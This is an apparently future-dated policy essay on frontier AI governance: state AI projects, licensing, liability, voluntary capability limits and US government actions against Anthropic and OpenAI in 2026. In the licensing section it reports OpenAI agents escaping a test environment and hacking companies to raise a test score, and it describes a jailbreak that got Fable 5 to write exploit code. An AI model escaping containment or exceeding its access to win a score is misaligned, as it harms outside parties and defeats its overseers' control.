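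He also uses "government project" very broadly. It need not be "literal nationalization", he writes, and might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture in which the laboratories "voluntarily" merge. So private firms could build superintelligence and he would still be right. Even the Manhattan Project relied on companies. DuPont built and ran the project's plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

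### Tabarrok's reply

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied within weeks in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*. He accepted that investment would grow a hundredfold, that this would produce AGI, and that armies would find AGI essential. But he argued that much the same was true of electricity, and no government set up a Manhattan Project for that. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet are also essential to modern armies, yet the state is only a customer for them, and often not the largest.

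Tabarrok's explanation is that governments can protect military secrets much more cheaply by guarding only the last few steps of the supply chain and leaving most of it open. An enemy with plenty of electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of the chain.

The B-29 bomber, which Aschenbrenner mentions, helps Tabarrok's case because Boeing designed it and it cost more than the Manhattan Project. Calls for crash programmes also often come to nothing. In 2009 some American policymakers wanted a concentrated energy research effort, and Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, examined the two precedents for Congress. No energy programme on that scale followed.

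Tabarrok argues that whether AI is more like electricity or the atomic bomb depends on how much work it takes to turn a model into something militarily useful. In 2024 it took a lot. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, an agent that surrounded a model with extra software, solved 14% or more. If most of the military value comes from the extra software and secret military data, a thief who steals only the model gets little.

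This part of his reply is less convincing now. By late 2025, AI developers were releasing models that could do much of a programmer's work, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how widely programmers have adopted them. A stolen model is worth more when it can plan and carry out tasks with less help.

A reader commenting on Tabarrok's post raises another difficulty, which is that electricity has no single hard step that a government could watch or control. A bomb-maker, by contrast, has to enrich uranium, and an AI developer has to assemble a huge cluster of chips. The need for a cluster makes it possible for a state to take over frontier AI, but does not show that it has to, since a government might decide to inspect the clusters instead of owning them.

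### The forecast at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to call him wrong. He predicted that the laboratories would merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. None of this had happened by December 2026. Anthropic had instead sold shares to the public. He also expected $10 trillion companies by about 2026, but the most valuable company, Apple, was worth $5.1 trillion on the day of Anthropic's share sale.

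Official interest has grown. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, thought this too narrow and preferred the model of Apollo, which drew on all of society. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it aims to give scientists better AI tools and does not take over any developer.

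Then, in June 2026, the administration cut off public access to an Anthropic model. This could count as the start of the project if any heavy government involvement does, since Aschenbrenner wrote that the national security state would get "very heavily involved". But that reading makes the forecast too vague for Tabarrok to disagree with, because he also expected governments to be extremely interested. By the definite signs, Tabarrok was ahead at the end of 2026, with about two years still to go.

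### Partnerships, partial control and China

Private firms and the state can also divide the work. Someone has to pay for a frontier model, build it, protect it and decide who may use it, but the same organisation need not do all four.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, grow gradually if that went well, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects, so that the largest training runs took place only at secure shared sites. He thinks this arrangement, which nobody has tried, could be safer and more legitimate than projects led by big companies or a single country. He does not say it is the only safe arrangement, and he writes that the case for it would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever more computing power.

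Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke used the looser term "soft nationalisation" in 2024 to describe how the American government could gradually gain control of AI companies without buying them, through security rules, contracts, export controls or seats on their boards. The government has begun to take small stakes in companies in other industries, including about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

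The events of June 2026 fit this description quite well. The government decided who could use a frontier model while private investors kept funding it, and five months later investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares. This shows that private funding and government control over releases can coexist, though one episode can't show how much control investors would tolerate.

China mixes state and private roles differently. The state has put tens of billions of dollars into making chips, and city governments invest in some developers. In 2025, for instance, funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. But companies build the models and compete fiercely. DeepSeek, the best known, grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its early work. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind the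 American frontier on average since 2023.

A seven-month gap may matter a great deal in a military race, but it is small for companies that cannot freely buy the best American chips. The Chinese record shows that a state can support and steer frontier AI without running the laboratories. It provides little evidence about whether a state laboratory could do as well, because companies built the systems.

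### Public and nonprofit models

Models that public bodies and charities have built themselves are a better test. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, makes the OLMo models and publishes them with their data and methods. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which released Falcon 180B in 2023.

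One rough way to compare models is by the amount of computation that went into training them. For most language models this is about

*6 × parameters × tokens*

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, such as DeepSeek V3, only those count. Berg and Ho give the figures for GPT-4 and for Grok 3, the largest known model when they wrote, and the formula gives the others.

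| Model | Builder | Released | Parameters × tokens | Computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | unpublished | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Falcon 180B | Abu Dhabi state institute | September 2023 | 180 billion × 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chinese company | December 2024 | 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 3 | xAI, an American company | February 2025 | unpublished | 4 × 10²⁶ |
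| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2, a nonprofit | November 2025 | 32 billion × about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

Of the public models, Falcon came closest to the frontier. Its builders used between a sixth and a fifth of GPT-4's computation, and it was more capable than GPT-4's predecessor but less capable than GPT-4. Two years later, the public models were much further behind. Grok 3 took more than 60 times as much computation as Apertus and over 300 times as much as Olmo 3. Ai2 compared Olmo 3 mainly with a mid-sized Chinese model, which it nearly matched, rather than with the best models of the day.

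Money explains a lot of this. In 2025 Ai2 won $152 million in support from the National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia, about one five-hundredth of what Anthropic later raised in its share sale. Tan and colleagues report that European governments divided their computing grants among models for different languages, so no project had enough computing power to reach the frontier.

They also mention an exception. Volunteers and nonprofits, some using public supercomputers, built image and sound models that matched or beat similar ones from closed laboratories at the time of release. Those models were far cheaper to train, so organisations that were not seeking a profit could afford to keep up.

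But money cannot fully explain the difference, because Apertus used almost twice as much computation as DeepSeek V3 and is much worse at mathematics. Skill is part of the reason. DeepSeek's engineers had a more efficient design and had spent years on experiments, whose cost does not appear in the table. Public institutions find it hard to hire such people. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

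Companies with many users have another advantage. Tan and colleagues point out that people's conversations with a model help its developer improve it, and that companies rarely share these conversations. A public laboratory could have as many chips as OpenAI and still lack its record of what hundreds of millions of people ask for.

The builders' aims also explain some of their models' distance from the frontier. The Swiss team wanted a model that anyone could inspect. They left out text from websites whose owners had objected, and included more than a thousand languages. Ai2 wants other scientists to be able to repeat its work. A team that mainly wanted the highest test scores would have made other choices.

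No university, charity or government laboratory is publicly known to have spent even $1 billion on training one general-purpose model. The absence of public bodies from the frontier therefore mostly shows that nobody has funded them to try. The companies' success is also limited evidence that frontier AI needs private firms, since they have had no public rival of similar size. Testing that claim would require a public laboratory with tens of billions of dollars, freedom to pay high salaries and several years to learn.

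### The anti-capitalist critique

Some critics object to the question because it assumes society should want the kind of frontier AI companies now build. In *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue that policies such as the European Union's AI Act put growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare. They blame lobbying by large companies, and say that developers pursue certain kinds of model mainly because they serve capital, while other people bear the social and environmental harms.

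Much of Ericson and colleagues' argument is that European data protection law assumes a rational, self-sufficient individual and treats everyone else as a vulnerable exception. The law lets a company collect personal data once someone has given informed consent. Ericson and colleagues reply that hardly anyone can understand how an AI system will use the data, and that one person's consent can affect others, because a company can combine many people's data to profile a whole group. They want policy to start from social well-being, fair distribution and democratic control of the technology's infrastructure.

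O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that advanced AI will be much more dangerous if people develop it in an economy that aims at endless growth. They would treat AI as a commons, cap the resources it uses and favour simple tools over systems that act on their own.

Even if all these criticisms of the present arrangement are correct, they do not show that a substitute would work. An AI laboratory under democratic control would still have to pay for chips, attract engineers and protect its models from theft, and voters might also want it to move fast. Ending private ownership would remove one reason to cut corners but leave others in place. States have raced each other without pressure from shareholders, most obviously in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet plutonium plant that poured waste into a river was not run for profit.

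Ericson and colleagues could fairly answer that the same standard applies to their opponents. OpenAI has shown that investors will pay for frontier AI, but it has not shown that only they could, and governments have hardly tested the public alternatives. Unlike defenders of a state project, the critics can also argue for a cheaper goal. A country that wants models its schools and hospitals can inspect and adapt may need better versions of Apertus and no share sale. Those models would not protect it from a hostile state with superintelligence, so the cheaper goal is not enough for anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's first premise.

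## Is licensing the only way to keep frontier AI safe?

Somebody has to decide if a frontier model is safe enough to use, whether a company or a government builds it. Supporters of licensing want a public authority to decide before the developer releases the model, and perhaps before training starts. Few of them write that only licensing would work, but their reasons together make a serious argument for that conclusion.

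The best-known early statement of those reasons is *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies published in July 2023. They argued that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that abilities spread quickly when somebody publishes or steals a model. They concluded that governments would have to set safety standards, find out what developers were doing, and enforce the standards. They saw licensing as one way to enforce them and would reserve it for the riskiest activities, where weaker measures looked inadequate.

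Dario Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so Anthropic asked only for transparency. By June 2026 he wanted outside testers to examine every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

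At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a wider law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company. It would also limit how fast developers can use AI to build better AI, and control the overall pace of frontier development. A developer that needed permission to exceed a speed limit would in effect need a licence to train, although none of these five elements is called a licence.

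### The case for licensing, premise by premise

1. A model may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted before training it.
2. Some of the harm it could do would be catastrophic and irreversible.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after somebody has published or stolen them.
4. Developers bear only part of the cost of an accident, and competition pushes them to hurry.
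5. Therefore, a public authority must approve each frontier model before its developer releases it, or even trains it.

The first premise has good support. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. But such surprises are a reason to test models and keep testing them after release, because users may discover new abilities months later that a single approval would miss.

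In the same incident, the agents escaped during testing, so a licence required only for release would have come too late. A licence required before training would have applied in time, but officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have to judge the developer's precautions instead, such as how well it isolates its test computers.

Irreversible harm is a reason to act before anyone gets hurt, because no court award can undo a pandemic. But this doesn't show that developers should need a license, since inspections, security rules and orders to stop can also take effect before any harm occurs.

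The third premise is the best argument for a check before release, but it applies fully only to developers who publish their weights. Anyone can copy published weights and often remove the safeguards with very little computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on their own computers, so they can withdraw one after release, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Approval before release does little to prevent theft, because a thief can take unreleased weights.

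On the fourth premise, Amodei (2026) agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks worse. That is a good reason to take the decision away from the developer or make the developer pay for the harm.

Together the four premises support a check by an outsider before release, but they do not settle what should happen if the outsider does nothing. Under licensing, the developer has to wait for officials to approve the release, but if officials can only block a release, the developer can go ahead unless they do so.

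A simple model shows when this difference matters. Let *q* be the chance that a new model is dangerous, *H* the harm it would do, and *D* the cost of delaying a safe model. Let *m* be the chance that officials who can only stop releases miss a dangerous model, and *e* the chance that licensing officials approve one by mistake. Licensing does better if

*q × (m − e) × H > (1 − q) × D*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *q* is 1%, *m* is 20%, *e* is 5%, *H* is $1 trillion and *D* is $1 billion. The left side is $1.5 billion and the right side is $0.99 billion, so licensing is better. If earlier warnings cut *m* to 10%, the left side falls to $0.5 billion and the power to stop releases is better. For someone who thinks the harm could be human extinction, *H* is so large that licensing is better whenever *m* is even slightly above *e*. But if *m* and *e* are equal, a licence adds only delay,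 however large *H* is. The argument for licensing therefore needs another premise, that every substitute would miss more dangerous models than a licensing agency would.

### Stopping a release without a licence

With a registry like Gillian Hadfield's, officials could suspend a model if the developer's disclosures revealed a danger, so the developer would no longer make the final decision about whether the model stays in use. Such a registry would deal with unexpected abilities about as well as a licence would, provided the disclosures are honest and officials can ask for more tests.

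Registration is weakest when developers publish a model's weights. If a developer registers a model and publishes its weights the same day, a suspension the following week achieves little. A waiting period would mostly solve this, and American competition law already has one. Since 1976, companies planning a large merger have had to notify the federal authorities and then wait, usually for 30 days. The merger can then go ahead unless the authorities persuade a court to block it.

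Anthropic has drafted a bill that also relies on the courts. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely, an adviser on AI governance, expects the effect to depend on the definitions, the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". The requirement that a risk be imminent could leave a serious gap, because a model that makes it somewhat easier to design a pathogen may be very dangerous over ten years without posing a risk that a judge would call imminent.

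### Private regulators

Private regulators could do the checking instead of officials. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the results it wants, such as a low rate of accidents, and require companies to buy supervision from a private regulator. These regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving those results, for instance by building software that automatically samples what a bank's AI system is doing. The proposal is meant to address two weaknesses in the usual approaches. Legislators and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and industry bodies that write technical standards end up making value judgements that citizens never authorised them to make.

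In a regulatory market, the state must still license the private regulators, audit them and force companies to use one. Such a market can replace a government agency that approves each model, but if a private regulator can forbid a release, the developer still needs approval, just as it would under a government licence.

Licensed private regulators respond to all four premises, if they work, but their results are hard to measure. A government can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients process too many fraudulent payments, but it can't judge AI regulators by counting catastrophes. Even if a regulator's clients have released 59 models without a catastrophe, the risk per release could still be nearly 5%, so the government could hardly tell a careful regulator from a lucky one. It would have to judge the regulators' methods, which needs the technical knowledge that the scheme aimed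 to get from the private sector.

Companies may also look for a lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate the mortgage securities they issued, and American regulators relied on the ratings. The agencies gave their highest grade to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark propose that governments write rules to protect the integrity of the private regulators, and they accept that their model won't suit all circumstances.

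Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a single body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the body and the federal government would oversee it. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could become a condition of selling in the American market. Having a single body would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient reviewer, but a body funded by the industry may be reluctant to offend its largest members.

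### Liability and insurance

Liability addresses the fourth premise. If developers have to pay for all the harm they cause, they have a reason to be careful even if no official has to approve their work. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell worked out when liability is better than regulation. It works well when companies know more about the risks than officials do, which is probably true of AI developers. It works poorly when companies can't pay for all the harm or may never be sued.

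The first of these weaknesses is severe for catastrophes. A developer with assets *W* that causes harm *H* with probability *p* expects to pay

*p × min(H, W)*

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that eliminated the risk, although society would gain ten times the cost.

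Compulsory insurance helps with smaller harms. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. But all American property and casualty insurers have only about $1 trillion of capital between them, and they have other risks to cover. Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per plant, so in 1957 Congress promised up to $500 million more from public funds and capped liability at the total. The plants also needed government licences.

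The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested a partial solution in 2024. When an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts could award extra damages to reflect the disaster that didn't happen. Developers would then pay for uninsurable risks in advance. This works only if small accidents happen before large ones and judges can estimate how much worse things might have been.

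*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to be supervised by a private body that the government has authorised. In return for meeting the body's higher standard of care, a developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Ball wants different approaches to run side by side because nobody yet knows which is best.

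The proposal addresses the first premise quite well, since a private body can change its tests faster than a legislature can change a statute. But a developer can stay out, and how much it gains by joining depends on how much it fears lawsuits. The developer in the example fears losing at most $500 billion, so it undervalues the protection just as it undervalues the safeguard. If it joins, it no longer pays for misuse, and safety then depends on the private body's standard. A voluntary scheme will not satisfy anyone convinced that one careless release could be catastrophic, but Ball aims only for "a modicum of order".

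### Limits that the laboratories agree on

In November 2026 OpenAI, through its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an arrangement that needs neither a licensing agency nor a court. Laboratories would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

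Pachocki would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next, and

*perplexity = e^loss*

If a model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to 50%, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means a better model, so under a limit, a laboratory would promise not to go below a set level.

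Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the idea a week later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. They wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

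Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a report from a Chinese news site, gives his reasons.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it practises solving problems and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Developers could also adjust their training, with very little effort, to make the loss look worse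 without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. He would also track ability after training, skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Better measurements would not make the laboratories keep their promises. Each would prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do, which is the prisoner's dilemma of Axios' headline. If breaking the agreement is worth *G* to a laboratory, the others catch it with probability *d*, and it then suffers a penalty *P*, self-interest will keep it honest only if

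*d × P > G*

OpenAI's proposal specifies no inspector or penalty, so the probability of detection (*d*) and the penalty (*P*) are close to zero, except for damage to a laboratory's reputation. Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed a staff statement that, according to The Decoder, acknowledges that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone and that tools for coordination don't exist yet.

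Voluntary limits have worked before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and scientists stopped until a conference agreed on precautions the next year. But few of them had money at stake, and American public funders soon made similar precautions a condition of their grants. AI companies also face a legal obstacle that the biologists did not. Ball warns that developers who share safety information may break competition law, and that they need the government or a private body to act as intermediary. Rivals who agreed to hold back their products would run a greater risk of breaking it, so they may need the government's permission even if there is no licensing agency.

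Of all the substitutes, a limit on capability leaves the fourth premise most open. But it applies while the model is still inside the laboratory, so it addresses an early stage of the danger that a release licence misses.

### Objections to licensing, and replies

Licensing might protect the companies that are already ahead. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have the lawyers and safety staff to get through a complicated approval process, but start-ups do not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Neely also warns that a regulated company tends to set standards it can meet.

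The usual reply is that a licence would apply only to the most expensive models. If training costs $1 billion, a $20 million approval adds 2%. But Ball estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about tenfold within a year. If the law keeps the same capability threshold, then after two years a start-up could train such a model for $10 million but would still have to pay $20 million for approval. Raising the threshold every year would spare the start-up, but it would also exempt models that can help make a pathogen. The government could instead pay for the tests, which would remove much of the burden on the start-up while keeping the check.

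It is hard to define which models should need a licence. Nobody knows which models are dangerous until somebody has tested them, so most proposals set a threshold based on computing power. Anderljung and his co-authors gave 10²⁶ operations as an example, and California chose the same figure for its 2025 transparency law. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than this in a single training run, and many took far less. They included models that advanced the frontier. A licence that counted only single runs would have missed them, though California's law also counts later training.

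Perplexity would at least reflect such gains in efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers it to computing power for this reason, but Kaplan's examples show what it misses. Ball would avoid thresholds for models and regulate the companies that build them. There are only a few such companies, officials can identify them easily, and the rules would cover everything a company does, including its unreleased models. This is a good answer for now, but it would work less well if a small, unknown group could reach the frontier.

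Critics also doubt that officials know enough to judge frontier models. The American aviation regulator, which Amodei takes as his model, relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators could pay more or hire outside testers, as Amodei suggests. But most alternatives to licensing also require expert officials, whether to read a developer's disclosures, audit a private regulator, or convince a judge that a release is dangerous. A shortage of experts is therefore a weak reason to choose one of these alternatives over licensing.

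In the United States, a licensing law might also be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraint", which stops people from publishing something until an official approves. Software can count as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a mathematics graduate student, challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before publishing encryption code online. A panel of federal appeal judges ruled in his favour in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

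Nobody knows whether courts would treat a model's weights the same way, because the weights are billions of numbers that no human can read as an argument or a story. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The government could argue that it was regulating what a model can do, such as break into computers, rather than what the model expresses. That argument is stronger for a test of hacking ability than for a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice.

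Even if weights are speech, some forms of licensing could be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film, and to prove their case there. A law that makes the government persuade a judge, as Anthropic's draft would, fits these requirements better than one that lets an agency refuse permission on its own. Since 2022, the Court has also required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, so a regulator could not safely base a licensing regime on an old, general statute.

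The constitutional objection concerns what the United States may lawfully do, so it does not bear on whether safety requires licensing. If licensing were the only way to keep frontier AI safe and the Constitution forbade it, Americans would have to amend the Constitution or accept the danger.

### Necessary, sufficient or one option among several

The case for licensing does not show that it is necessary. A duty to notify officials, a waiting period, outside tests and a court that can quickly block a release would together address all four premises without a licence. This combination is untried for frontier AI and might not work in practice. Licensing comes closest to being necessary for very capable models whose developers want to publish the weights. If officials missed a single deadline to block publication, the release could not be undone, and requiring explicit approval is the safest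 protection against slow or overworked officials.

A licence would not be sufficient either. It would not stop a thief, a foreign developer outside the authority's reach, or an AI agent that escapes during testing. Approval also doesn't guarantee safety, since the Boeing 737 MAX had its regulator's approval when it crashed.

A broader requirement than licensing is easier to defend. If one release could do irreversible harm, and the developer has reasons to take the risk, then somebody outside the company must know about the model beforehand and be able to hold it back. Liability alone does not meet this requirement, and neither does a voluntary agreement without inspectors. Licensing, regulatory markets and a registry with a waiting period could all meet it, but whether they are adequate depends on details such as how good the tests are and how fast officials can act.

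American legislators have so far been more willing to require testing than to create a power to refuse licences. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July 2026 to require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risks, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House version has no such requirement, and the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

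## What happened when governments acted without a licensing law?

No federal law required AI developers to get approval for a frontier model in 2026. But in June, while legislators argued about testing, the Trump administration forced one company to withdraw its two best models and persuaded another to hold back its newest.

### The order of 2 June

In May, President Trump scrapped a draft executive order that, according to The Next Web, proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. He later signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which sets up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they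 share it with "trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, though news reports often described it as a wait before public release. The order doesn't say how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing only prevents officials from citing the section on frontier models as authority for licensing. A later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

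### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 is available to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody, which had the effect of a recall even though the letter hadn't ordered one.

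The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor and supplier of its computing power, had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

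Anthropic then tested eight other models, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But the report also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

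Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July after 19 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

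Before Fable 5 launched, government testers, their British counterparts, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. A licensing agency relying on the same tests would probably have approved the model. In June, officials used the power to stop a model after its release, and a government can have that power without a licensing regime.

### The legal basis

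The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Anthropic therefore faced a formal licence requirement, but it came from export law and concerned foreigners' access to the models.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered nearly all foreigners, including British and French citizens, and didn't specify a military-intelligence use. The other provision, from the export control statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

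It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

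The government could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. *Harvard Law Review* questions this argument because engineers can also recover a finished program's source code, with difficulty, and the deemed export rule still exempts finished programs.

Rozenshtein finds a better argument for the department. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. The department's case for blocking access is strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights, though some of them may have been the people best able to fix the problem.

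A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. If the legal doubts are as serious as they look, the government's power over releases depends partly on developers choosing not to challenge it in court.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI complied when two White House offices asked it to restrict GPT-5.6, a request reported on 25 June in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model the next day to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

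Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company also complained about it, writing that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch.

This is the clearest case of de facto licensing, since OpenAI waited for official approval although no law required it to. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. That is plausible but may not fully explain why OpenAI waited, since Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

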